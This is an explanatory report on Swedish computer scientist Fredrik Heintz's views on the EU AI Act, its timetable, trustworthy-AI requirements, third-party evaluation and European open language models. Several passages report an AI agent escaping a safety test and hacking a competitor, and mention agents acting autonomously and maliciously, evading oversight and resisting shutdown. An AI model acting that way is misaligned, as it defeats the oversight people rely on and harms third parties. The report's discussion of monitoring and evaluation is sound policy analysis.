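# Fredrik Heintz's views on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

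## Who Fredrik Heintz is and what the AI Act does

Fredrik Heintz is a professor of computer science at Linköping University in Sweden who has advised the European Union on artificial intelligence since 2018. He supports rules for AI, but argues that if Europe writes rules without building its own AI, it will stay dependent on systems that others make. When one of his projects to build European language models won EU funding, he said, "We have to lead through innovation, not only through regulation" (Linköping University, 2023). The AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was still a draft at the time. It became law in 2024, and since June 2026 Heintz has sat on the expert panel that advises on enforcing it.

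### Career and roles

Heintz works on trustworthy AI, autonomous systems and the intersection of machine learning and logical reasoning. He first became involved in regulation through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in June 2018 and which published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019. The group was independent, although the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a large Swedish research programme that he now co-directs, has described him as Sweden's representative in it. He told WASP that someone approached him and asked him to apply, which he attributed to his posts as chairman of the Swedish AI Society and director of WASP's graduate school.

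He then ran two EU research projects. His staff page, Linköping University's *Fredrik Heintz*, lists him as coordinator of TAILOR from 2020 to 2024. TAILOR was a network of 54 partners in 20 countries that worked on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI with about €12 million from the EU. It also advised the European Commission on research strategy. TrustLLM followed, with €7 million. According to Linköping University's *TrustLLM*, it ran from 1 November 2023 to 31 October 2026 and aimed to produce an open language model for Swedish, Danish, Icelandic, German and Dutch. His staff page also lists a grant from the EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, for work on a training pipeline for language models that comply with the AI Act, so Heintz has had to deal with the Act as a developer as well as an adviser.

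He is also vice president for AI research at Adra, a partnership through which researchers and companies help the European Commission decide what AI research to fund. In 2023 he told WASP that the Commission had added a new funding call because his working group thought Europe needed one, which is an example of influence over EU funding rather than regulation.

The Swedish government appointed Heintz to the Swedish AI Commission on 7 December 2023, as one of ten members under the industrialist Carl-Henric Svanberg. He told Linköping University (2023) that he hoped to bring technical expertise and his experience of AI work in the EU. The commission had until July 2025 but delivered its report, *The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden* (2024), in November 2024 because its members thought the political decisions were urgent. It later reissued the report as SOU 2025:12, with the impact assessment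 that Swedish rules require.

Heintz was a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He is also one of three Swedes on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on powerful models. The Commission appoints members for renewable 24-month terms and takes at most three from any one country. It announced the panel on 1 June 2026, although EU-level governance, including the panel, should have been in place by 2 August 2025.

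His role in CLAIRE is less clear. CLAIRE is a non-profit association of European AI researchers, launched in June 2018, that campaigns for "human-centred" AI and more research money. Heintz signed its founding petition, along with more than 2,000 others, and told WASP in September 2018 that he wanted broad investment in AI for everyone in Europe, not a limited sum that benefits a few large companies. In 2020 he spoke to Linköping University about ideas "we presented" within CLAIRE. The most specific description is in a podcast biography by the media company Hyperight, which places him in CLAIRE's "extended core team". The biography is undated but also calls him TAILOR's coordinator, so it probably dates from between 2020 and 2024. His staff page lists no CLAIRE post. The evidence suggests that he was an active member at some point, perhaps an organiser, but CLAIRE's papers, including the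 extensive comments on the draft AI Act it sent to the European Commission in August 2021, can't be assumed to reflect his views.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places duties mainly on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. The duties are stricter for riskier systems. IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, names four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

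The AI Act bans AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. Since 2 December 2026, for example, no company may sell an app intended to make realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent.

The Act classes systems as high-risk in two ways, which the timetable below treats differently. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI that works as a safety component in a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device, is high-risk if an outside body must check the product. Providers may sell high-risk systems but must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. A provider whose system falls within an Annex III use but poses no significant risk of harm can avoid the full requirements by documenting that assessment and registering the system.

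Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements. For example, the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial. Most everyday software, such as a spam filter, is minimal-risk and has no special requirements of this kind. The risk level generally depends on what a system is for, not on the technique it uses, so the same image-recognition method could be minimal-risk in a photo album and high-risk in a hospital scanner.

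That logic works poorly for a large language model, which has no single purpose. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-source models get some relief.)

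Providers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk have further duties. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The threshold is a proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure. Providers of models above it must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion and theft. They can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission alone supervises these models, through the AI Office, whereas national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

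### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus on AI

The rules apply in stages, and in July 2026 the EU changed several of the dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the changes:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the AI literacy duty and the first bans |
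| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement begins, also for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for older systems to mark synthetic content |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in operation |
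| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

The last two dates are the main change. The Annex III rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, sixteen months earlier, and the Annex I rules from 2 August 2027, a year earlier. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules were delayed because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities. Lawmakers reasoned that without them, compliance would cost far more than necessary.

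The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, *digital omnibusförordning om AI* (2025) in the Swedish version, would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The Commission estimated that its proposal could save companies and authorities between €297 million and €433 million. It made no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. Parliament backed the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, as the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) records, six days before the old high-risk deadline.

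Some of the other changes lighten the load on companies:

- Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level. They must take measures to support that understanding. (The European Commission had proposed moving the duty to itself and the member states.)
- AI in a product counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A function that merely adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify.
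- Machinery leaves the direct reach of most of the Act. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- Several reliefs for small and medium-sized companies now extend to somewhat larger ones, which the law calls small mid-caps.

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. It added bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. These cover apps built for the purpose, as well as any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material if its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

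A less visible provision may matter as much as the delay. A high-risk system already on the market before the new deadline can stay there, and its provider can keep selling new units of the same model, without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Some older systems may therefore remain outside the rules well after 2028.

As of December 2026, the AI Office can enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models, but the high-risk requirements, which critics of the Act's costs often have in mind, don't yet apply to anyone. Arguments that those requirements protect people or stifle companies, including Heintz's, are therefore forecasts.

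### What counts as evidence of his views

Groups wrote much of what carries Heintz's name, so readers could easily credit him with opinions he has never voiced. The evidence consists of his own statements, texts he wrote with others, and reports by bodies he sat on.

His own statements are the best evidence of his views, but they have weaknesses. Many are only a sentence or two in a university news item, with little room for qualifications, and some are translated from Swedish. He made his 2023 remark about innovation and regulation before the Act's text was final, so it cannot be a verdict on that text, let alone on the version of July 2026. He also has a stake in some of what he recommends, since he calls for public investment in European language models and has led that kind of project. That is no reason to doubt his sincerity, and people who build models know things about them that others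 don't, but it is relevant when weighing his views.

A co-authored text is good evidence of a position Heintz accepts, because each author answers for the whole text. It is weaker evidence of how he would put that position himself, because a co-author may have written a given sentence or chosen the emphasis. The main example is a 2026 article on European AI sovereignty in healthcare, published in the journal *Acta Orthopaedica*, where he is the last of five authors.

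How much a group's report shows about Heintz's own views depends on what his membership involved. He signed the Swedish AI Commission's Roadmap, so he evidently found it acceptable as a whole. But company executives and heads of government agencies signed it too, so a single complaint in it, such as the one that EU rules had delayed the launch of AI services, should be attributed to the Commission unless he repeats it himself. The International AI Safety Report is much weaker evidence. Senior advisers reviewed a draft, and the writers used their comments where they saw fit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, and it makes no specific policy recommendations, so it cannot show what Heintz thinks of the AI Act.

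Heintz sometimes presents CLAIRE's positions as his own. In 2020 he said that the European Commission's new AI strategy was fully in line with what "we" had presented in CLAIRE, and he went on to describe ideas such as a European research hub modelled on the physics laboratory CERN (Linköping University, 2020). No comparable statement connects him to the association's 2021 comments on the draft Act.

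Members of the Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity, so Heintz does not represent Sweden or his university there. His seat shows that the European Commission values his expertise. Members have also signed declarations of confidentiality, so his advice may never become public, and the panel's collective opinions will be no better a guide to it than the Roadmap is.

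## Trustworthy AI and outside scrutiny of powerful models

The High-Level Expert Group that Heintz joined in 2018 published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Chalmers' *EU's AI act could face implementation challenges* describes the EU's guidelines as the basis of the AI Act. Under the guidelines, AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. They set out seven requirements based on four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and end with a list of questions developers can use to check their own systems.

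The guidelines were voluntary. Heintz (2020) presented them in October 2020 in a talk titled *AI och EUs digitala framtid* ("AI and the EU's digital future"). By then, the European Commission was considering legal requirements for high-risk uses. His slides reported results from the Commission's public consultation, which drew 1,215 contributions. In it, 42% wanted a new legal framework, another 33% wanted changes to existing law, and 3% found existing law fully sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion. Heintz added no verdict of his own. His slides closed with eight priorities for Europe, including research funding and education, but none concerned legislation.

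### Which requirements became law

Most of the seven requirements did turn into duties for high-risk systems, largely in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

| Requirement in 2019 | Duties for high-risk systems | What the duties leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Providers must design systems that people can oversee; deployers must give that task to competent staff | Wider questions of human autonomy |
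| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data | Most of privacy, which EU data protection law covers |
| Transparency | Technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for deployers | A general right to have every output explained |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data; compliance with EU accessibility rules | A duty to consult the people affected |
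| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Environmental impact and wider effects on work and society |
| Accountability | Quality management, record-keeping and conformity assessment | Compensation for harm |

Societal and environmental well-being is the clear omission. The Act's preamble recalls all seven requirements as non-binding principles, and it leaves environmental sustainability mostly to voluntary codes of conduct. (Providers of general-purpose models must generally document how much energy their models use.)

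### Turning requirements into tests

A legal duty to make a system fair or robust is hard to enforce unless someone can check the result. The *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, a collective text from TAILOR, the research network that Heintz coordinated, is largely about this problem. TAILOR's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022) names Michela Milano and Marc Schoenauer as the main authors of the first draft, which more than 80 people discussed at a workshop in February 2022.

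The roadmap accepts the risk-based approach of the AI Act, then still a proposal, and calls trustworthiness crucial in high-risk applications. It also argues that trustworthiness matters commercially, because companies, governments and other users won't adopt a system they consider unsafe, and an accident can set back a technology even if its benefits outweigh its risks. This is perhaps the strongest argument for regulation from Heintz's circle, because it doesn't set safety against innovation. But it is incomplete, because a careless company that suffered all the harm from its accidents would have good reason to be careful without a law. The case for legislation is stronger if one company's accident also harms bystanders and makes customers distrust its competitors.

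Heintz's own endorsements are more general. In 2020 he told Linköping University that he was particularly happy that the EU's agenda put humans at the centre. An undated report by the Brazilian outlet O Mundo Diplomático, probably from 2025, describes a visit to Brasília and São Paulo to present the EU's approach to legislators. The report quotes him on meeting the people who work on AI regulation and on presenting Sweden's roadmap, but not on the merits of sorting AI by risk.

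According to TAILOR, companies need three kinds of method for each requirement: one to assess whether an existing system complies, one to repair it if it does not, and one to design a compliant system from the start. The difficulty varies by requirement.

- **Explainability:** Developers can build a model that people can understand directly, or explain an opaque one afterwards, for example by imitating it with a simpler model. TAILOR wanted standard measures of how good such explanations are, including their fidelity to what the model actually does.
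- **Robustness:** AI researchers have mostly measured performance on fixed benchmarks. A model can do well on those and still fail when its surroundings change or someone attacks it. TAILOR therefore called for estimates of how often and in what circumstances a system fails, and for evaluation in the real setting.
- **Fairness:** Auditors can compare decisions across social groups, but must first choose a measure of fairness, and a correlation alone may mislead them about the cause of a difference.

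When the roadmap came out, Heintz told Linköping University (2022) that justice could mean distributing resources equally or giving everyone what they need to reach the same level, and that philosophers have debated the definition for hundreds of years.

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and that 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfect predictor approves exactly those people, so it makes no errors in either group, but its approval rates are 60% and 40%. To approve 50 from each group, the bank would have to refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would not. The predictor passes a fairness test that compares error rates and fails one that compares approval rates, and more engineering won't settle which test is right.

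The requirements can also conflict. For example, adding noise to personal data protects privacy but may make a model less accurate or its decisions harder to explain. TAILOR's later *Handbook of Trustworthy AI* has a chapter for each of the seven requirements, but covers some parts of them more than others. For example, it concentrates more on privacy than on data governance, and more on the sustainability of AI than on its effects on society. This focus suits a technical research network, but it also means TAILOR did less on some of the questions the Act leaves open.

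After the project ended, *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) found a persistent gap between the Act's requirements and the means of showing that a system meets them. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has also identified gaps between Articles 9 to 15 and existing safety standards. It proposes breaking broad properties down into trees of smaller claims, each of which a developer can support with evidence.

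In 2022 Heintz said it was good to show how many research problems remained before AI could be trustworthy. He also thought that the legal specialists who write many EU and national proposals lacked expertise in AI. "Legislation and standards must be based on knowledge," he told Linköping University. The high-risk rules were later delayed, partly because technical standards were late, which fits that concern. But better-informed drafters might not have avoided the delay, since some of the missing knowledge did not exist.

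Heintz doesn't seem to think developers should wait for complete answers. At a seminar on ethics in language models, he said of his own project, TrustLLM, "Perfect is the enemy of good" (Linköping University, 2025). A regulator who must set a passing mark for fairness or robustness faces much the same problem.

### A missed shoulder dislocation

Medical imaging is a standard example of why AI needs rules. *The AI Act is changing the landscape of artificial intelligence*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, contrasts film recommendations, where a mistake hardly matters, with the review of cancer patients' X-rays. In September 2026, Heintz and four co-authors published a case in which AI was involved in a serious mistake. The first author, Li Felländer-Tsai, works in orthopaedics at the Karolinska Institute and its hospital, so she probably contributed more to the clinical account than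 Heintz did.

*A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* (Felländer-Tsai, Loutfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an elderly patient who had pain and reduced movement in the left shoulder after a fall. An AI system found a fracture of the upper arm bone in which the pieces had not moved apart. A radiologist confirmed the fracture and did not mention a dislocation. An emergency doctor with little experience of reading X-rays trusted the radiologist's report and consulted an orthopaedic surgeon, who heard about the fracture and recommended a follow-up in two weeks. New X-rays then showed that the shoulder was dislocated, and a second look at the first images confirmed that it had been from the start. The patient was left with a complete tear of the rotator cuff and very limited movement.

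The paper blames anchoring bias, the tendency for a first finding to shape every later judgement. It also warns against giving remote advice without seeing the images, and calls for changes to medical training. One case can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common, since radiologists also miss injuries without it. The paper notes that AI helps less experienced readers detect fractures.

Heintz and his co-authors do not apply the Act's human-oversight duty to this case, so this analysis is not theirs. Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A separate article requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

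These duties might have helped at the first step. The article does not state whether the developer designed the system to look for dislocations. If the system was not designed to do so, the radiologist could have learned from clear instructions or an on-screen notice that it had checked only for fractures, and might then have examined the joint more carefully.

But a qualified person did review the images, and agreed with the AI. Article 14 requires a provider to make good oversight possible, but it can't guarantee that a radiologist will notice everything. It doesn't require a second reader either, because the Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. The Act had even less bearing on the later errors, because the emergency doctor and the surgeon relied on a colleague's account rather than on the AI system. Hospital routines, such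 as requiring a consulted surgeon to see the images, would have addressed those errors more directly.

Felländer-Tsai and colleagues write that the Act, together with EU laws on medical devices and data protection, significantly affects daily clinical practice. But the high-risk duties for medical devices don't apply until August 2028, and systems already on sale by then may be exempt for longer.

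### Third-party evaluation of powerful models

Heintz's most recent remarks on AI risk concern models with a much wider range of abilities than the X-ray system in the patient case. They followed an incident in which an AI agent broke out of a safety test and hacked a competitor, after which OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. *Svensk professor om AI-risken* (Söderlund, 2026), an article in the business newspaper Dagens PS, reports his comments on Aktuellt, a news programme on the public broadcaster SVT. He was not afraid that AI would wipe out humanity, but he saw reason to worry about how unpredictable some models are. He said it was a big challenge that there is very little insight into the systems and that very few third parties evaluate them. More outside evaluation would increase transparency and understanding.

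Söderlund also quotes him as calling the risk "low" but impossible to "rule out". Both quotations are fragments that give no probability or time period, so they could fit quite different estimates. They do show that his support for outside scrutiny doesn't depend on believing that extinction is likely.

Heintz's view that extinction is not an immediate fear has some support. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, on which he was a senior adviser, judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. But the report appeared early in the year, and Axios adds that AI agents have since acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the feared scenarios.

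His complaint about evaluation points to a gap in the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, but the Act lets them rely on their own staff for much of this. Companies that sign the code of practice also commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, however. Heintz did not say in the reported remarks whether outside evaluation should be compulsory or who should pay for it.

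### What the Scientific Panel and the European Commission can do

The Scientific Panel gives outside experts a formal role, but no power over companies. According to the European Commission, it warns the AI Office about systemic risks, advises on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, and supports market surveillance. Its members' expertise includes cyberattacks, misuse and the measurement of computing power. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* notes that members are not allowed to have ties to AI providers. Heintz was coordinating TrustLLM when he joined the panel, so the Commission evidently did not consider that work disqualifying.

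The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, which Article 90 of the Act describes. It can lead to action against a provider in several steps:

1. The panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.
2. It sends the AI Office a reasoned alert with the relevant facts and a contact point for the provider.
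3. The European Commission, after informing the board of member states' representatives, may use its powers to assess the matter. It doesn't have to. It may also designate the model as one with systemic risk, even if training took less computing power than the Act's threshold.
4. The Commission can require documents and information from the provider. The panel can't do so itself, but can ask the Commission to request information that it needs for its work.
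5. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can demand access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts, who may be panel members.
6. The Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

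The Commission doesn't need an alert to start. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access. Global Campus of Human Rights' *How is ChatGPT regulated by the EU AI Act?* explains that providers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it. This gives the Commission someone to contact. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

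The fifth step comes closest to what Heintz asked for on Aktuellt, since it can give independent experts access to a model even if the provider objects. But it covers investigations of particular cases, not routine outside testing of every powerful model.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, and how well people can monitor models. The European Commission published the topics but no individual contributions.

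### Too heavy or too weak?

Some critics think the Act requires too much of developers. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the original proposal, said in Brighteye Ventures' *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that the EU's model had become too complex, broad and rigid. He would start sector by sector, with a few clear high-risk uses. Fredrik Erixon, of the think tank ECIPE, argues in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* that the Act should be cancelled and replaced with a better one. Ebers is milder in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that regulating by risk is right, that important parts of the Act depart from this approach, and that the Act itself provides the tools to correct this.

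Heintz has not answered these critics directly. His 2022 complaint about legal drafters who lack AI expertise overlaps with theirs, but he proposed involving researchers rather than having fewer rules.

Other critics fear that the rules are too weak or too slow for the most capable models. Larsson and Hildén (2025), in *Flip or Flop?*, examine the stricter tier for systemic-risk models as a "pacing problem", in which technology develops faster than the law. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, yet a model can do damage during that period, as the agent that escaped during a safety test illustrates. The exemption may be narrower than it looks, because providers of systemic-risk models must manage risks throughout a model's life cycle, which the European Commission's guidelines treat as beginning with the main training run. Still, a company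 that never intends to sell a research model has a stronger claim to be exempt.

The third-party evaluation Heintz calls for would address part of this criticism, since outsiders may find dangerous behaviour that a developer has missed or has reason to play down. But evaluation alone would not contain a model that had already escaped, and a check just before release would come too late to prevent an accident during development. Heintz has not said publicly whether the law should give outside evaluators access during development.

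## Why he says Europe must build AI as well as regulate it

Of Heintz's publications, the article that describes the missed shoulder dislocation makes the fullest case for European AI. Felländer-Tsai and colleagues published it as a "perspective", a short opinion piece, and offer little data to support its policy claims.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A handful of technology companies control the large language models that increasingly shape what people read and believe. Owners outside the EU hold most of the computing power.
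2. The AI Act and the EU's laws on medical devices and data protection set rules for these systems, but rules don't give Europe the ability to build any.
3. If other countries design and control the critical models, data pipelines and chips, Europe will negotiate from weakness. It will also write rules for systems it doesn't truly understand.
4. Europe must therefore invest in its own AI or accept being a "digital consumer economy".

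In medicine, Saba and Marino (2026) make a similar case in *Beyond regulation*, a comment in a Lancet journal. They argue that rules can restrain harmful uses but don't create datasets, computing capacity or trustworthy models. They also want independent European centres to test medical AI before it enters routine care. This is closer to what Heintz asked for on Aktuellt than anything he proposes in his own article.

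The third step is the weakest, because the EU's bargaining power comes largely from the size of its market, and the European Commission can fine a provider or restrict its model without owning a model itself. But a threat to remove a model is only credible if Europe can manage without it, so a European alternative would strengthen the regulator only if it were good enough to switch to.

CLAIRE, the association of AI researchers, had made much the same case three years earlier in *AI made in Europe* (2023), which warns that dependence on foreign AI is growing quickly and that "regulation without innovation" won't solve the problem. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens prepared the statement, and Heintz is one of five named contributors, so it is fair to attribute its general line to him.

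In the statement, CLAIRE expected the AI Act to protect people at least to some extent, but criticised the EU for spreading its funds over many modest projects in the mistaken belief that coordination would make them add up to something large. CLAIRE wanted a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research centre with far more computing power than Europe had. It compared this to the Human Genome Project, in which governments paid for a public effort so that a single company would not control the knowledge. The comparison is limited because scientists could finish sequencing the genome, whereas a language model soon becomes outdated and someone has to pay for the next one.

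Heintz made a similar point for himself in November 2023, when he called TrustLLM "an important step towards large-scale investments in Europe" (Linköping University).

### Why small, open models

The 2026 article is less ambitious about scale. It treats copying the biggest models as unrealistic and recommends models that are small enough to run on local computers, open to inspection, and specialised for particular languages, sectors or public tasks. These would be cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient than the biggest models. A hospital could run one on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere.

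"Open" can mean two things here. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Outsiders need this additional information to check how a model came to behave as it does.

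A German case shows the benefit of open training data. In July 2026 a consortium released Soofi S, a fully open model with a strong focus on German. Outsiders found that its training data contained rephrased questions from GPQA, a science test the developers had used to evaluate the model. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the developers had missed this because scores on the test rose at a normal pace during training. They dropped the test and recalculated the results for all 16 models in the comparison, and the ranking stayed the same. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding the error if the training data had been secret.

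Openness also makes the article's own aims harder to achieve. Felländer-Tsai and colleagues want models that Europe can "own, govern, and export", but once a developer has published a model, anyone can copy and change it. Europe could still use and improve the model, but it could not control what others do with it.

### The three proposals

The first proposal is a central EU fund for small open models, with long-term mandates instead of short project cycles. The article gives no amount for the fund. It attributes Europe's position to underfunding and fragmentation, and European efforts are certainly fragmented. Besides TrustLLM and Soofi, Europe has EuroLLM, whose models cover all 24 official EU languages, and OpenEuroLLM, which was still training small test models in March to find the best mix of languages (OpenEuroLLM, 2026). Sweden has SE.LLMA, a two-year project within WASP, which Heintz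 co-directs. The project's Swedish models will build on existing open European ones (WASP, *SE.LLMA*).

A central fund could stop these teams from repeating each other's work, but it could also reduce useful competition. Soofi S outscored EuroLLM's largest model within months of that model's release, and a single fund might have backed only one of them.

The second proposal is shared computing, data and algorithms for universities, smaller companies and public bodies. The article calls the EU's AI Factories, a network of 19 supported computing centres, a promising start. One of them, Mimer, is at Heintz's university. Mimer has helped more than 200 European companies prepare data and use supercomputers since April 2025, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU body that funds supercomputers. Data may be harder to share than computing. Around 60 people from industry, government and research met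 in Stockholm in September 2026 and concluded that Sweden needs closer collaboration to make good Swedish text available (Linköping University). Much of the best text belongs to authors and publishers, and SE.LLMA is trying to work out how to pay them.

The third is to build tools for AI Act compliance, risk management and auditing into model development from the start. This is sensible because a developer who must summarise the training data and respect copyright can record the source of each text when collecting it, but may be unable to reconstruct those sources two years later.

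### TrustLLM, his own attempt

TrustLLM brought together eleven partners from six countries. In slides from October 2024, Heintz (2024) asked "Can you Trust ChatGPT?" and answered "No!", because its maker revealed little about the training data and ChatGPT invented facts and references, though he added that it was still useful. According to the project's page, TrustLLM would produce the most powerful and trustworthy language models in Europe, trained on more text than any earlier European AI (Linköping University). Heintz described a less exact goal to the Norwegian partner NTNU, saying he would be happy with a reference model that attracted global attention.

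*Periodic Reporting for period 1*, published by CORDIS, the EU's service for research results, covers the first half of TrustLLM, to April 2025. By then the team had trained a model with 7.8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 17 varieties of Germanic languages. It outperformed models such as Llama-2 7B, which Meta had released in 2023, before TrustLLM began, but this was a modest achievement by 2025. EuroLLM, another European project, had used more text, about 4 trillion tokens, to train a model of similar size. Apart from research papers, CORDIS lists no results beyond the state of the art. The models may have improved in the second half of the project.

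Some of the other results may last longer than the model:

- EuroEval, a platform that compares language models on seven tasks in eight languages.
- Adapters, small add-on modules that improve an existing model's command of a language, for Icelandic and Faroese. Commercial developers have little reason to put much work into languages with so few speakers.
- Datasets for measuring bias in Danish and Dutch.

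The project also trained people, which a comparison of TrustLLM's model with its rivals would not show. Fraunhofer and the German AI Association, both TrustLLM partners, went on to take part in Soofi. Michael Fromm, one of Soofi's technical leaders, co-wrote several of the papers listed in CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*.

Heintz's EuroHPC grant for a compliant training pipeline is the closest he has come to putting the third proposal into practice, but his staff page gives no results from it. TrustLLM had already built software that extracts text from web pages in line with the EU's rules on data mining, which let rights holders opt out. Such work seems to be needed. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty*, about another team's project, says that "very few" existing open models comply with the Act, although a team seeking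 computing time has reason to stress the gap.

### €7 million and €30 billion

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. The planned investment is about €30 billion, more than 4,000 times TrustLLM's €7 million grant. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) puts the public share at up to €10 billion, with private investors to provide the rest. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion had been committed. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids.

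The two sums also pay for different things. TrustLLM's grant went to research, such as preparing data and training and testing models. The team used public supercomputers, so the full cost was probably more than €7 million. The gigafactories will provide processors, data centres and networks on which others can train and run models. ERA Portal Austria (2026) says they are for work on "advanced frontier models", the most capable ones. Heintz and his co-authors would rather not join the race to build these models.

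Small models need much less computing. Soofi S took about 253,000 hours of processor time to train. At an assumed price of €3 an hour, that is roughly €760,000, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. If the article is right about small models, Europe mainly lacks people, good text and steady funding, and gigafactories would do little to fix that. If Europe wants frontier models instead, €30 billion may be too little, because The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* puts the American technology giants' spending at 20 times as much.

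### Are small European models good enough?

The article offers EuroLLM as evidence that a European consortium can build competitive systems, and cites a news item from 2024. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on the project's largest model, allows a better test. Its developers compared the model with others of similar size:

| Test | EuroLLM-22B (European, fully open) | Mistral 3.2 24B (French, open-weight) | Gemma 3 27B (American, open-weight) | Qwen 3 30B-A3B (Chinese, open-weight) |
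|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, EU languages | 65.6 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 80.6 |
| School mathematics, EU languages | 77.8 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Programming | 53.9 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Translation, EU languages | 83.9 | 79.7 | 84.0 | 82.2 |

EuroLLM-22B matches the best of these models in translation but trails all of them in everything else. The developers ran the comparison with "reasoning" switched off, the step-by-step work that helps some models with hard problems, so the real gap is probably wider.

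Soofi S's results are similar. It scores 56 on German competition mathematics, against 76.5 for a newer Qwen model, but ties with that model on knowledge specific to Germany. It also beats an Nvidia model with the same architecture by 15 points on German proficiency. Because the two differ mainly in their training, this lead supports the article's claim that models made for particular languages can be better at them.

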